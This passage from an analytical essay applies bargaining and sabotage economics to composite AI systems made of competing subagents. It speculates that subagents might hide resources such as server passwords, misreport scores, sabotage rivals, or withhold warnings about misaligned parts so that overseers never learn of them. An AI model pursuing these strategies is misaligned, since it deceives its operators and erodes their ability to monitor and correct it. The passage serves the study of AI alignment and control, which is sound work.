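The half-unit gains in the previous section therefore apply to impasse payoffs, starting with the first unit. With exit options, the first 50 units are worth nothing and each unit after that is worth a full unit. A subagent that gathers outside resources gradually, and can use them only after leaving, would get no reward until it had gathered more than 50 units. Damaging a rival's exit option also gains it nothing if the rival wasn't going to leave.

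In the last row of the table, the rival's exit option of 40 would have been irrelevant at an even split, but it matters here because the other subagent's impasse payoff would otherwise have pushed the rival down to 35. Even a modest exit option therefore limits how much a subagent can lose when somebody sabotages its position inside the composite. A subagent that expects sabotage might sensibly look for somewhere else to go, although doing so gains it nothing if no sabotage occurs.

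Impasse payoffs can also matter far more than the half-unit rule suggests. In another version of Rubinstein's model, each subagent loses a fixed amount per round of delay instead of a percentage. If the subagent that makes the first offer loses 1 per round and its partner loses 2, the first subagent gets the whole 100. If the losses are reversed, it gets only 1. Real negotiations are unlikely to be so extreme, but in this version a subagent could win almost everything by making its rival lose slightly more from each delay than it does.

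### How far the principle holds

Economists' outside option principle says that poor exit options don't affect the deal. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested it against the conventional method, which treats the exit option as a fallback and splits what remains. They report that the principle predicted the deals better than the conventional method did.

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, reach a compatible conclusion from a set of general requirements on bargaining rules. They separate what a party gets when nobody has formed any group from what it gets by going off alone. Nash's rule subtracts the first payoff, while the second only sets a minimum. But if a modeller treats the two as the same, requiring that the units and zero points of utility not matter leads back to the conventional method. The disagreement is therefore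 largely about which situation a fallback describes.

Whether the principle holds depends on when a party can leave. In the model above, a subagent can leave only after refusing an offer, so its partner always has a last chance to keep it. Avner Shaked studied the opposite case, in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses *its* offer, and so can present that offer as final. Binmore and colleagues report that this game has several equilibria, some in which the other side believes the ultimatum and others in which it doesn't. Shaked was thinking of markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. AI agents that exchange messages and can close a connection at will seem at least as close to his case as to face-to-face bargaining.

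A third party can also make the outcome less certain. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* considers a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the first buyer and 30 to the second. If everybody is very patient, the outside option principle predicts a price of 50, because the seller would never actually accept 30 from the second buyer. This holds when the players' strategies depend only on the current state of the bargaining. If their strategies can also depend on earlier moves, the seller might get any price from 50 to 100.

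Another exception seems especially relevant to AI systems, because their operators can stop them in the middle of an argument. Binmore and colleagues allow for a random event that ends the talks against everybody's wishes. Let λ be the rate at which such events occur, b_i what subagent i gets after one, and ρ_i the rate at which it discounts the future. If an endless impasse is worth nothing, the number that goes into Nash's formula as subagent i's fallback is:

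q_i = λ × b_i / (λ + ρ_i)

Suppose a breakdown would leave one subagent with 40 and the other with nothing, and both discount the future at the same rate. If λ is very small, the split stays close to 50–50. If λ equals the discount rate, the first subagent's effective fallback is 20 and it gets 60. If λ is three times the discount rate, the fallback is 30 and it gets 65. A subagent can therefore gain leverage from a server it could use only after a breakdown, even if it would never choose to leave, as long as a breakdown might happen anyway.

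### Separate spheres and division managers

Some economic models of marriage treat a couple's arrangements as a bargain in which each spouse could threaten divorce. Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, instead use non-cooperation within the marriage as the fallback. If the couple can't agree, they stay married but stop coordinating, and each spouse looks after the responsibilities that traditional gender roles assign to them.

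In the separate-spheres model, it can matter which spouse receives a cash payment, because the recipient controls the money during a quarrel. Suppose the state pays a benefit only to married couples. In a pure divorce-threat model, it shouldn't matter who receives it, since neither spouse would get it after a divorce. But in the separate-spheres model, if the couple have 100 to share and a payment worth 20 is the only difference between their positions in a quarrel, the share formula gives the recipient 60. Lundberg and Pollak say that paying the mother instead of the father can change the distribution but need not. It might make no difference, for instance, if both would spend the money on the same household needs and the other spouse contributed less.

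A subagent that can't leave is in a similar position. Its share depends on who controls the accounts, files and routine decisions during a disagreement. It could gain from a resource that has no value outside the composite, such as permission to run the next job while the others are still arguing.

Division managers in a firm, by contrast, can resign and take their skills and contacts with them, which gives them leverage. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's model of a company, they cultivate outside options to extract more from headquarters. Under the outside option principle, though, a manager who would get 100 anyway gains nothing from a rival offer of 80, while an offer of 120 should bring a raise. Searching for that offer also takes time away from running the division, even if the manager never leaves.

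### Finding allies

With three or more subagents, some might leave together. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) extends Nash's rule to cover this. The parties still subtract each party's own disagreement payoff before dividing the surplus. A group's threat to leave only rules out agreements that every member would do better by abandoning. The threat has no effect if no member would want such an agreement anyway, or if the proposed deal already gives the group enough.

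Suppose three subagents can share 120 and would get nothing alone, so they split it evenly and get 40 each. If two of them could make 70 by leaving together, or 35 each, the split wouldn't change, because both already get more than that. If they could make 90, or 45 each, the even split would fail because both would gain by leaving.

But an agreement among all three needs to give only one ally 45, because the pair will leave only if both gain. With these invented figures, Vohra and Ray's rule gives one ally 45 and the other two subagents 37.5 each. The other ally ends up worse off than if the alliance had never been possible, and the rule doesn't determine which ally that will be. By contrast, if one subagent raised its own impasse payoff from 0 to 15, it would get 50 straight away and the others would get 35 each.

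Outside allies are therefore useful only if the threat to join them is good enough, and even a good threat may benefit somebody else. How good the threat is also depends on what the remaining members would do. Vohra and Ray illustrate this with three identical countries that can each pay to control pollution, where each unit of control benefits all three equally. If all three cooperate, each gets about 3.46. If one leaves, the other two still do better by cooperating with each other than by splitting up, and they get 2.89 each. The country that left gets 3.50, because it benefits from their pollution control without sharing the cost.

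Each country would therefore prefer to be outside. Keeping all three in would take about 10.49 in total, but full cooperation produces only 10.39. Cooperation therefore breaks down, even though the countries can make binding agreements and pay each other, and their total falls to about 9.27. The country outside hasn't gathered new resources or damaged anyone else's. Leaving is a good option for it because the others go on producing something they can't keep from it.

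In two other examples, leaving alone is much less attractive. If one of three identical firms leaves a price-fixing cartel, the other two stop cooperating, which removes the benefit of leaving. In a research race between three firms, the other two keep cooperating and outcompete the one that left. A subagent thinking of leaving would need to know which of these examples its own composite resembled.

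All these figures also depend on the bargaining rule. Binmore and colleagues describe another result of Shaked's, in which three players take turns proposing how to divide a pie and all must consent. If a round of delay reduces the pie's value by no more than half, any division can be an equilibrium.

### The subagent that could warn people

People outside the composite could be allies too. In a parenthesis in *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests that an aligned subagent might gain influence because it could warn people outside about the other subagents. He gives this as an example of how safety measures that an AI can subvert may still change the negotiations inside it. He doesn't model the bargain, but the difference between exit and impasse helps to show when the ability to warn people could give the subagent influence.

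Suppose an aligned subagent and another subagent split 100 units of value equally, and the aligned one can give a warning that would lead people to retrain the whole system. Giving the warning is much like leaving the bargain. If the aligned subagent expects retraining to produce an outcome it values at 30, it prefers its current 50, so its threat to warn people isn't credible. If it expects an outcome it values at 60, it can demand 60 without giving the warning.

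A warning might instead lead people to watch the rival subagent more closely while the dispute continues. If that cut the rival's impasse payoff from 20 to 0 and left the aligned subagent's at 20, the aligned subagent would get 60 instead of 50. A small improvement in supervision could therefore help the aligned subagent even though a threat of retraining did not.

This idea has a problem that Ngo doesn't discuss. The aligned subagent gets better terms by keeping quiet, so people may never learn that part of their system is misaligned. If it cares enough about people knowing the truth, it will warn them whatever its rival offers, so it has nothing to trade. If it accepts a deal, people have to hope that its idea of a good deal is close to theirs. A misaligned subagent with access to the same channel could also threaten to accuse its rivals, truthfully or not, so the aligned one has a lasting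 advantage only if people can check what they are told.

One commenter on the post is more optimistic about coalitions in general and thinks well-coordinated members would detect a subagent's bid for power early and stop it. The commenter also points to the Persian and Roman empires, which often gave local communities stronger guarantees for their traditions than those communities could have expected on their own. The empires thus offered their members more than their exit options did. That gives members a good reason to stay, but it doesn't determine how they will treat each other if they do.

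### What this means for the three kinds of composite AI

For an AI, the answer depends on whether a subagent can leave, whether it can keep what it gains, and whether it can act on the world without the others. None of these sources analyzes those questions for AI systems, so what follows is inference.

A latent goal, which acts only through the output of the whole network, can't leave in any ordinary sense and has no account of its own in which to keep a server. Any compute the network acquires is available to the whole network, though it may suit one goal better than another. A latent goal's closest equivalent to an impasse payoff is whatever the network does when its goals conflict and none prevails. If the network tends to refuse a request in that case, a goal that favours caution benefits from deadlock. A latent goal that could plan would therefore have more reason to influence these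 default behaviours, or to weaken its rivals' hold on them, than to look for resources elsewhere. The main exception is training, because a goal that could affect how the next version of the network learns might in effect have somewhere else to go.

Members of a designed council may only score proposals and vote. They can't leave, and they own only what the rules assign to them. If the system does nothing when a vote fails, the member that minds inaction least has the advantage. If it continues with the last approved plan, the members who liked that plan lose little by waiting, and every vote on a new plan is partly a vote on what the next fallback will be. A member could still seek outside resources by persuading the council to acquire them and set them aside for its use, but the other members would have good reason to ask what the resources are for. Without their consent or a flaw in the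 design, its opportunities are mostly inside the council, such as misreporting its scores or blocking decisions.

Teams of AI instances most closely resemble the firm with ambitious managers. An instance with its own tools may be able to rent a server, approach another team or stop cooperating without asking its teammates. If it can use the server during a dispute, it gains leverage immediately. If the server would help only after the instance left the team, it provides leverage only if it is good enough to make leaving worthwhile or if the operators might break up the team anyway.

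An instance is more likely to be able to gather outside resources than to own them. The operator usually controls the accounts, and the instance may lose everything it has gathered when its task ends. If it records the server's password in a log that the whole team can read, its rivals can use the server too, and a resource that improves every instance's fallback equally doesn't change their shares. To keep its advantage, the instance would have to hide the password or the server itself. A team of instances has the most opportunity to gather outside resources, but doing so may well require some of the same concealment as sabotage.

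## Three forms of sabotage and the conditions that favour them

An instance that hides its server's password keeps its teammates from using something they might want, but few people would call that sabotage. It would look much worse if the same instance kept quiet about a fault that was about to ruin a teammate's work. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at why a subagent acts as well as what it does.

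Inward leverage-seeking takes three forms:

- Degrading a rival means lowering what it can produce, or what it would get without an agreement, for example by deleting its files.
- Hiding information means keeping back or distorting facts that a rival would use, or that whoever settles the shares would use.
- Wasting shared assets means using up or destroying something the composite holds in common.

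Each form counts as sabotage only if the subagent acts deliberately and does so because another subagent's loss improves its own share. This follows *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, which defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning and benefits the saboteur materially.

### Competition, punishment, error and some hard cases

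Competition also leaves rivals worse off, but only by comparison. If the experimenter runs better experiments and wins more compute, its rival's files, tools and information are still as good as they were.

Like sabotage, punishment harms a rival on purpose, but it usually responds to a broken rule or an unfair act, and the punisher often doesn't expect to gain from it. The two are harder to tell apart when the punisher also writes the rules. Chowdhury and Gürtler's example is Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59% of the vote in Burma's 1990 election. The military junta presented her house arrest as a punishment, but it removed a political rival.

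Damage caused by error is not sabotage, because the subagent did not intend it. For example, a subagent might overwrite a rival's file because two scripts happened to use the same name.

Purposes are hard to observe, especially in an AI, but changing the payoffs is a practical way to test for them. If a subagent stops doing the damage once its share no longer depends on how it compares with its rival, it was probably doing the damage to improve that comparison.

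This test helps when a subagent withholds a fact that nobody asked for. Suppose the experimenter notices a wrong setting that will crash its rival's overnight job, and says nothing. If it did not realise that the setting mattered, its silence is an oversight. If it was busy and would have kept quiet even with nothing to gain, its silence is unhelpful but not sabotage. If it would normally have spoken up but kept quiet because the crash would raise its own share, it has hidden information in the relevant sense, even though it told no lie and disobeyed no instruction.

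Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, defines "sabotage" more broadly, as everything from physical destruction to strategic withholding of information, and even helping less. Counting reduced help as sabotage seems too broad here, because a subagent that stops helping a rival to make time for its own work is competing with the rival rather than sabotaging it.

A truthful accusation can also meet the definition of sabotage. If Ngo's aligned subagent warned people about a misaligned rival in order to gain influence, it would be degrading that rival for its own benefit, though people would presumably be glad of the warning. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about politicians who expose an opponent's lies. An act can therefore be sabotage without being bad for anyone outside the composite.

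### A contest for one prize

The bargaining formulas give how much a subagent gains by weakening a rival, but they don't determine how much sabotage it will choose. Contest theory is better suited to that question. In a contest, each participant spends resources on winning a prize and doesn't get them back if it loses. The prize in a composite AI might be control of next month's compute, which goes to whichever subagent has performed best.

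Two contestants each choose an amount of productive effort, e, and an amount of sabotage, s. Each one's performance is its own effort, minus the damage its rival does, plus some luck. Suppose each unit of lead adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, and the winner gets 60 more than the loser. A unit of effort is then worth 0.6, and so is a unit of sabotage, because it changes the lead by the same amount.

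Both activities get harder as a contestant does more of them. Let the cost of a little more effort be e/a per unit and the cost of a little more sabotage be s/b per unit, where a is productive ability and b is the ease of sabotage. A contestant keeps going until the next bit costs as much as it is worth, so:

e = a × 0.01 × prize gap

s = b × 0.01 × prize gap

If a is 10 and b is 5, each contestant does 6 units of work and 3 of sabotage. The sabotage cancels out, each wins half the time, and half of the work is lost. The table changes one condition at a time for both contestants, again with invented numbers.

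| Conditions | Productive effort | Sabotage | Output left per contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize gap 60, a = 10, b = 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Prize gap rises to 90 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sabotage becomes twice as easy (b = 10) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Each unit of sabotage carries an expected penalty of 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Productive ability halves (a = 5) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Concealment increases sabotage by lowering the expected penalty. With a fine of 4 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.4 per unit of sabotage. If concealment halves the chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 and sabotage doubles from 1 to 2.

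In this version, weak contestants sabotage no more than strong ones but work less, so sabotage makes up more of what they do. They may sabotage more in absolute terms if work and sabotage compete for the same time or attention. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Christian Deutscher and colleagues in which work and sabotage are substitutes. The less able contestant works less and sabotages more, and data from German professional football fitted this prediction.

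Edward Lazear was the first economist to emphasise the prize gap. Managers often defend similar pay for different workers as good for harmony, although it may discourage the better workers. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argued that when rewards depend on comparisons between workers, compressing pay reduces uncooperative behaviour, so some compression is efficient.

The invented contest gives a rough version of the argument. Raising the gap from 60 to 90 increases the output left per contestant from 3 to 4.5, but it also increases each contestant's total costs from 2.7 to about 6.1. If a unit of output is worth 1, the gap that creates the most value after costs is:

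best prize gap = 100 × (a − b) / (a + b)

The best gap is 100 when there is no sabotage (b = 0), about 33 when b is 5, and zero when sabotage is as easy as work. Robert Drago and Geoffrey Turnbull, whom Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, recommended against holding a tournament where sabotage is a serious threat.

Effort and sabotage needn't rise together as the prize grows. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes Amegashie's own model, in which two players can first raise each other's costs and then compete. They don't sabotage each other until the prize passes a threshold. Beyond it, a larger prize increases sabotage but not productive effort. A composite AI whose subagents don't sabotage each other at low stakes could still be close to that threshold.

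Laboratory results mostly support the simpler pattern. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009) reports an experiment in which effort and sabotage both increased with the gap between the winner's and losers' wages. Participants sabotaged less when wages were generous and when the instructions used the word "sabotage".

The fixed-prize model assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on what the contestants do. This fits a composite AI poorly, because subagents often share what they have jointly produced. Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón studied contestants who divide their total output according to what each contributed. Sabotage still raises the saboteur's share, but it also shrinks the total. The fixed-prize model therefore tends to overstate the gain from sabotage, except where the prize is fixed, such as a single slot on a server or the deciding vote on a plan.

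### More rivals, and the choice of target

When there are more than two contestants, sabotaging one rival also helps the others, as it does in bargaining, whereas productive effort helps only the contestant that makes it. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that sabotage is therefore a "small number" phenomenon, meaning it is more likely when there are few contestants.

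*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) shows that, with three contestants, an extra unit of effort adds exactly as much to a contestant's chance of winning as sabotaging both rivals by one extra unit each. This is because moving up by one unit has the same effect on the ranking as pushing everyone else down by one.

If the rivals are equally strong, sabotaging one of them is therefore worth half as much as working. Among eleven equal contestants, it is worth a tenth as much by the same reasoning. The bargaining formula for n subagents gave the same ratio, even though it involves no contest or luck.

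There is little direct evidence on how the number of competitors affects sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention one experiment in which the size of the tournament made no difference, but each act of sabotage hit every opponent at once, so no opponent was left unharmed to benefit from it. Shinohara considers teams that compete with each other while their members can also sabotage their own teammates. The resources used up in such a contest always increase with the number of teams, but they don't consistently rise or fall as each team gets larger.

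According to Münster, when three or more contestants know each other's abilities, those who sabotage target the most dangerous rival. A contestant has to beat everybody to win, so damaging the likely winner changes the result more often than damaging a weak rival, whom the contestant would probably beat anyway.

In one version of his model, the damage subtracts from the victim's output and a saboteur's costs depend only on its total sabotage. If every contestant works and sabotages all the others to some degree, they all have the same chance of winning, however unequal their abilities. The most able may then decide not to enter, and one of the least able wins.

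Chowdhury and Gürtler report a three-person experiment by Oliver Gürtler and colleagues that found both effects. Participants aimed more sabotage at whoever was leading before the final round. Because a lead would make them targets, they worked less in the early rounds. In a composite AI, a subagent that has visibly acquired a good server might also be sabotaged, which would give it another reason to hide the server.

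The most able contestant isn't always the target, though. Münster shows that contestants who are easy to damage attract more sabotage and win less often. In Kong-Pin Chen's model, where the effect of an attack depends on how much damage others are already doing, the contestant with the best expected performance doesn't necessarily suffer the most.

Huang and colleagues find that the better target for sabotage also depends on how prizes are awarded. When only the winner gets a prize, the stronger rival is the better target, but when everyone except the worst performer gets one, the weaker rival can be. If the operators of a team of AI instances regularly replaced the lowest scorer, the other instances might therefore have reason to sabotage the weakest so that it stayed last. This is an inference from the theory, and the researchers in this literature did not have AI in mind.

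### What happens in workplaces and sport

Field evidence of sabotage is scarce because saboteurs rarely keep records. The best-known workplace study is Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey's 1998 survey of Australian employees. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that employees in the survey helped each other less when their own pay depended on relative performance. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) describes the same result in terms of promotion, with workers putting in less "helping effort" when they had more to gain from being promoted.

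Chowdhury and Gürtler take this as evidence that sabotage matters in practice, because sabotage is the opposite of help. That inference seems too quick, since a worker who helps less may be spending more time on work that will earn the promotion. The survey shows that competition reduces cooperation, which hurts the firm, but it doesn't show that anybody wanted a colleague to fail.

Sport has better records of sabotage. In 1995, Spanish football raised the points for a win from two to three. Since a draw is worth one point, this doubled the gain from winning instead of drawing. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams responded by fielding more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and that they committed more fouls. According to Carpenter and colleagues, an early version of the study found no net change in scoring.

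Garicano and Palacios-Huerta count the extra defenders as sabotage, which stretches the word, since defending is a normal part of football. The fouls are a more convincing example because their main purpose is to stop an opponent from playing well and the rules penalise them. Whether or not the defenders count, the larger prize led to more productive effort and more sabotage, as it does in the invented contest. In that contest the extra work outweighs the extra sabotage, whereas in Spain the two seem to have roughly cancelled out.

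Julio del Corral and colleagues also studied the Spanish league, comparing the seasons before and after the change. Teams that were ahead became more likely to have a player sent off. Sendings-off were less common when the goal difference was large, presumably because a foul was then unlikely to affect the result.

A 2009 rule change in judo let each fighter commit one illegitimate defensive act without a penalty, which provides a test of what happens when sabotage is punished less. Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues studied 1,422 world championship fights from before and after the change. Amegashie reports that such acts increased considerably, and that weaker fighters were more likely to commit them and stronger fighters more likely to suffer them. These findings match the predictions about how penalties affect sabotage and about who sabotages whom.

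Close contests also seem to encourage sabotage. In handicap horse races, the better horses carry more weight to make the race closer. Alasdair Brown and Subhasish Chowdhury studied 9,646 British races from 2010 and found substantially more interference between horses in handicaps than in other races. If the same held inside a composite AI, two subagents of similar strength would have more reason to sabotage each other than a strong one and a weak one would.

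Amegashie cites an experiment in which participants sabotaged less when their victims would learn who had done it. Facing the same opponent again may also restrain people. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, found that people who met the same competitor throughout a series of tournaments chose sabotage less often than people whose competitors changed. The group with fixed competitors also performed worse, because its less able participants did poorly. But other experiments that let victims and saboteurs retaliate against each other have produced escalating vendettas.

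### When those who inform a decision gain from it

If someone else judges competing subagents using their own reports, deleting a rival's files is a crude way to win. In 1988 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed "influence activities", the effort people in an organisation put into steering decisions that affect them. The decision-maker often can't ignore these people, because they have the information the decision requires.

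Suppose a composite AI has an allocator that divides compute according to what two subagents report about the value of their projects. The true values are 60 and 40, and each subagent adds 20 to its report. If the allocator corrects for this by subtracting 20 from each report, it recovers the true values. But a subagent that honestly reported 40 would then get credit for only 20. Both subagents therefore have to keep exaggerating to get credit for the true value of their projects, and any effort they spend making the inflated figures believable is wasted.

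The allocator could end the exaggeration by ignoring the reports, but it would also lose the accurate information in them. Firms face a similar choice over promotions. William Chan, whom Carpenter and colleagues cite, argued that influence activities can lead firms to recruit outsiders for jobs they would otherwise have filled from within.

Carpenter and colleagues tested this kind of misreporting in their own experiment. They paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend half an hour preparing letters. Each student typed a name and address into a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. Afterwards, each student counted the envelopes in the others' boxes and rated the quality of one from each box. A supervisor did the same, and a US Postal Service letter carrier later assessed the work independently.

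Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win a $25 bonus for the highest adjusted output. In one bonus condition, only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the other, the students' assessments of each other also counted, so a student could win by marking down better workers. The table gives the average per student.

| Condition | Envelopes completed | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by peers |
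|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate only | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, supervisor's assessment | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, peers' assessments included | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus increased output when peers had no say in it. When peers had a say, output fell below the level under plain piece rates, and they reported about two fewer adjusted envelopes per student than the letter carrier did.

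Output fell because the students expected unfair reports; nobody had destroyed an envelope. Only 60% of those in the last condition thought that others would report their output correctly, compared with 88% of students overall. When Carpenter and colleagues controlled for these expectations, the condition no longer had a negative effect on output. An overseer who looked for damaged work in such a system would miss most of the loss, because it comes from work not being done.

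The students also held back. Each would have had the best chance of winning by reporting zero for everyone else, but only nine of the roughly 280 reports in that condition put a rival's count at zero. Students systematically undercounted a rival's output only when the rival had produced more than they had. An AI subagent that cared only about its share and expected no check on its reports would have no reason to hold back.

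But some of the hostility had no strategic purpose. In the bonus condition where only the supervisor's assessment counted, students still marked each other down by nearly one adjusted envelope, although the difference was only marginally significant. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to an emotional response to competition, which they estimate could account for 47% of the underreporting in the last condition. That part isn't sabotage by the definition used here, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same proportion from AI subagents.

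### Using up what everyone shares

Subagents can waste a shared asset without any hostility. Suppose five of them share a server, and one is considering a job that it values at 3 but that would delay all five equally, for a total loss of 10. Its share of that loss is only 2, so it runs the job and gains 1, while the group suffers a net loss of 7. This is the same problem as the experimenter's spending from the common budget, except that here the subagent isn't seeking leverage.

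The problem gets worse as the number of users grows. Suppose that each job on the server is worth 12 minus the total number of jobs, because every job slows the others down. The best total is six jobs worth 6 each, for a value of 36. If each subagent instead chooses the number of jobs that is best for itself, given what the others are doing, the results are:

| Subagents | Jobs each | Total jobs | Value of each job | Total value |
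|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

With eleven subagents, each runs only one job, which looks modest, but together they lose more than two thirds of the server's possible value. Konrad's effect weakens as rivals multiply, because attacking any one of them then brings less benefit. The risk thus shifts from targeted attacks towards overuse as a composite grows from a council of two to a large team of instances.

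Overuse turns into sabotage when a subagent wastes an asset because its rival needs it more. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of retreating armies that burn crops so that the enemy can't eat them. Suppose the composite keeps an archive that would be worth 30 to the rival if talks failed, but only 10 to the experimenter. Deleting it lowers the rival's fallback by 30 and the experimenter's by 10, so the gap between them moves by 20 in the experimenter's favour. Under the equal-split formula, the experimenter's share goes up by 10, as long as the joint plan doesn't need the archive.

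Resource gathering and sabotage are hard to tell apart from outside. A subagent that fills the server with jobs may want the results, or to keep its rival from running anything, or both. Changing the payoffs would help distinguish these motives, for instance by giving the rival separate hardware and seeing whether the first subagent still runs as many jobs.

Sabotage can even reduce the waste. In the table, two subagents run four jobs each, and the total value is 32. If one blocks a single job of the other's, seven jobs remain and each is worth 5. The saboteur's payoff rises from 16 to 20 and the victim's falls from 16 to 15, so the total rises to 35. Chowdhury and Gürtler make the general point that sabotage may be beneficial when it discourages wasteful effort. Here, there is a net benefit only if carrying out the block uses up less than 3 units of value and the victim doesn't block a few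 jobs in return.

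## When growth shifts the balance between subagents

Blocking a rival's job on an overcrowded server can leave the whole composite better off. But a subagent may also have reason to block an acquisition that would increase the composite's total resources. The acquisition can strengthen a rival subagent in every later bargain, and the first subagent may end up with a smaller share of the larger total.

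### A profitable acquisition that one subagent vetoes

Suppose the experimenter and its partner share compute over two periods. As in the earlier example, the joint value is 100 and both fallbacks are 20, so each subagent gets 50 per period. They are considering a specialised server, which either subagent can veto. The server would lower the joint value to 90 in the first period and raise it to 130 in the second.

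The server suits experiments. Under an agreed schedule, the experimenter already has decent hardware, so the server adds only 30 to what the two subagents can achieve together. In a dispute, the server would be the only good hardware the experimenter could reach, and would raise its fallback from 20 to 70. The experimenter would then get 90 in the second period and the other subagent 40.

| | Experimenter, both periods | Partner, both periods | Total |
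|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 200 |
| Purchase without conditions | 45 + 90 = 135 | 45 + 40 = 85 | 220 |
| Purchase, with 25 paid to the partner first | 20 + 90 = 110 | 70 + 40 = 110 | 220 |
| Purchase, with the server unusable in a dispute | 45 + 65 = 110 | 45 + 65 = 110 | 220 |

The partner would lose 15, so it vetoes a purchase that would leave the pair 20 better off. More generally, if an acquisition adds g to the joint value and r to its owner's fallback, the other subagent's share changes by (g − r) / 2 in each later period. That subagent will refuse whenever r is larger than g, even if the acquisition is free.

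A side payment of more than 15 and less than 35 would leave both better off. The experimenter has to pay it before the server arrives, because afterwards it has no reason to give up any of its 90. Or the two could bind themselves to run the server only while an agreement is in force, which would keep both fallbacks at 20.

The side payment is harder to arrange in a longer relationship. In each further period with the server, the partner loses 10 and the experimenter gains 40. With five later periods, the partner would need more than 55 in advance, but the experimenter has only 45 to give. The purchase therefore fails, although it would leave the pair 140 better off. The experimenter could offer instalments, but the partner would have to trust it to keep paying. The rule about disputes works for a relationship of any length, provided that the rule holds.

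### Rajan and Zingales on lost opportunities

The veto is an instance of a more general argument. In *The Tyranny of Inequality*, Rajan and Zingales (1995) begin by observing that closely related parties often pass up deals that would benefit both, leaving peace treaties unsigned and inefficient regulations in place. They reject hidden information, the usual explanation for failed bargains, because these parties know each other too well.

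Their explanation begins with two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and cannot write a contract that covers every aspect of their relationship. They must settle later whatever the contract leaves open, so each party's property rights in the relationship depend on how their dealings go. A decision that increases the total value may therefore also change who can claim it. If the parties could separate the size of the total from its division, they would always choose the largest total and then argue about the shares. Since they can't, they sometimes turn down an opportunity that would increase the total, even when they could have written a perfect contract for that opportunity.

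In the server example, the price and delivery date are easy to put in a contract, but the later disputes are difficult.

Rajan and Zingales conclude that cooperation fails most severely when one party has relatively poor opportunities to produce anything. They suggest this may be why inefficient parties often have so much influence.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

One reason for that result is that a less productive party gives up less output when it fights. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, model two parties that each divide their resources between butter, which they can consume, and guns, which determine how they share the butter. For subagents, guns would be any effort that wins a larger share without producing anything, such as sabotage or lobbying an allocator.

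Suppose each party has 100 units of resources, and its share of the butter equals its share of the guns. One party can turn a unit of resources into four units of butter, and the other into only one. The less productive party gives up less butter for each gun, so it makes about 83 guns to its rival's 42. It gets 167 of the 250 units of butter, and the more productive party gets 83.

If each had produced butter and kept it, the productive party would have had 400 units and the poor producer 100. The poor producer is therefore better off fighting. To prevent a fight, the productive party would have to hand over more than 67 units and trust the poor producer not to arm anyway.

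A party can also be poor because it starts with fewer resources. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that the poorer side in a power struggle often improves its relative position because it rationally puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. In the same model, two equally productive parties with resources of 120 and 80 make 50 guns each. This takes 42% of the richer party's resources and 63% of the poorer one's, and they share the butter equally. If the resources are 120 and 30, the poorer party spends everything on guns and gets about 37 units of butter, more than the 30 it could have made by itself.

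The paradox has limits. Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground when conflict is decisive enough that a small lead in fighting effort brings a large advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the exact equality in the first case may not hold under more general assumptions about production. Yvonne Durham, Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith found support for the paradox in a 1998 laboratory experiment.

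This is compatible with the earlier bargaining result that the stronger bargainer has more to gain from attack. Strength there meant the ability to win a large part of the surplus, while Hirshleifer's result is about having little to lose by not producing. A subagent could be poor and still bargain well, in which case it would have both reasons to attack.

### Buying cooperation inside a company

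Companies offer a closer parallel than armies because their divisions share an owner. *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models power struggles between two divisions. Each division can make an investment that pays off best if both cooperate, or one that mainly benefits that division. NBER's *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of an earlier version, gives the example of Gucci handbags and perfume. Both lines benefit from the brand's reputation, but either could cut quality to raise its own profits at the other's expense.

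When the divisions have similar resources and opportunities, headquarters moves money from the one with poor opportunities to the one with good ones, as it should. When they differ a lot, it may instead give money to the weaker division so that its managers have a reason to cooperate. This is an inefficient investment, but it prevents a worse distortion, much as the experimenter's 25 prevents a veto.

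Rajan and colleagues tested this on 108,050 yearly observations of individual business segments, taken from American company accounts from 1979 to 1993. Diversified firms were worth 9.6% less on average than comparable single-business firms, although some were worth more. Firms with more diverse divisions tended to be worth less, and this diversity also helped predict which way funds moved.

These are correlations, and a firm's existing troubles might cause it both to diversify and to lose value. Still, they suggest that an operator who wants very different subagents to cooperate may end up giving compute to the one that uses it worst. But the operator of an AI team can usually replace an uncooperative instance more easily than a company can replace a division.

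### Concessions that make the next one harder to refuse

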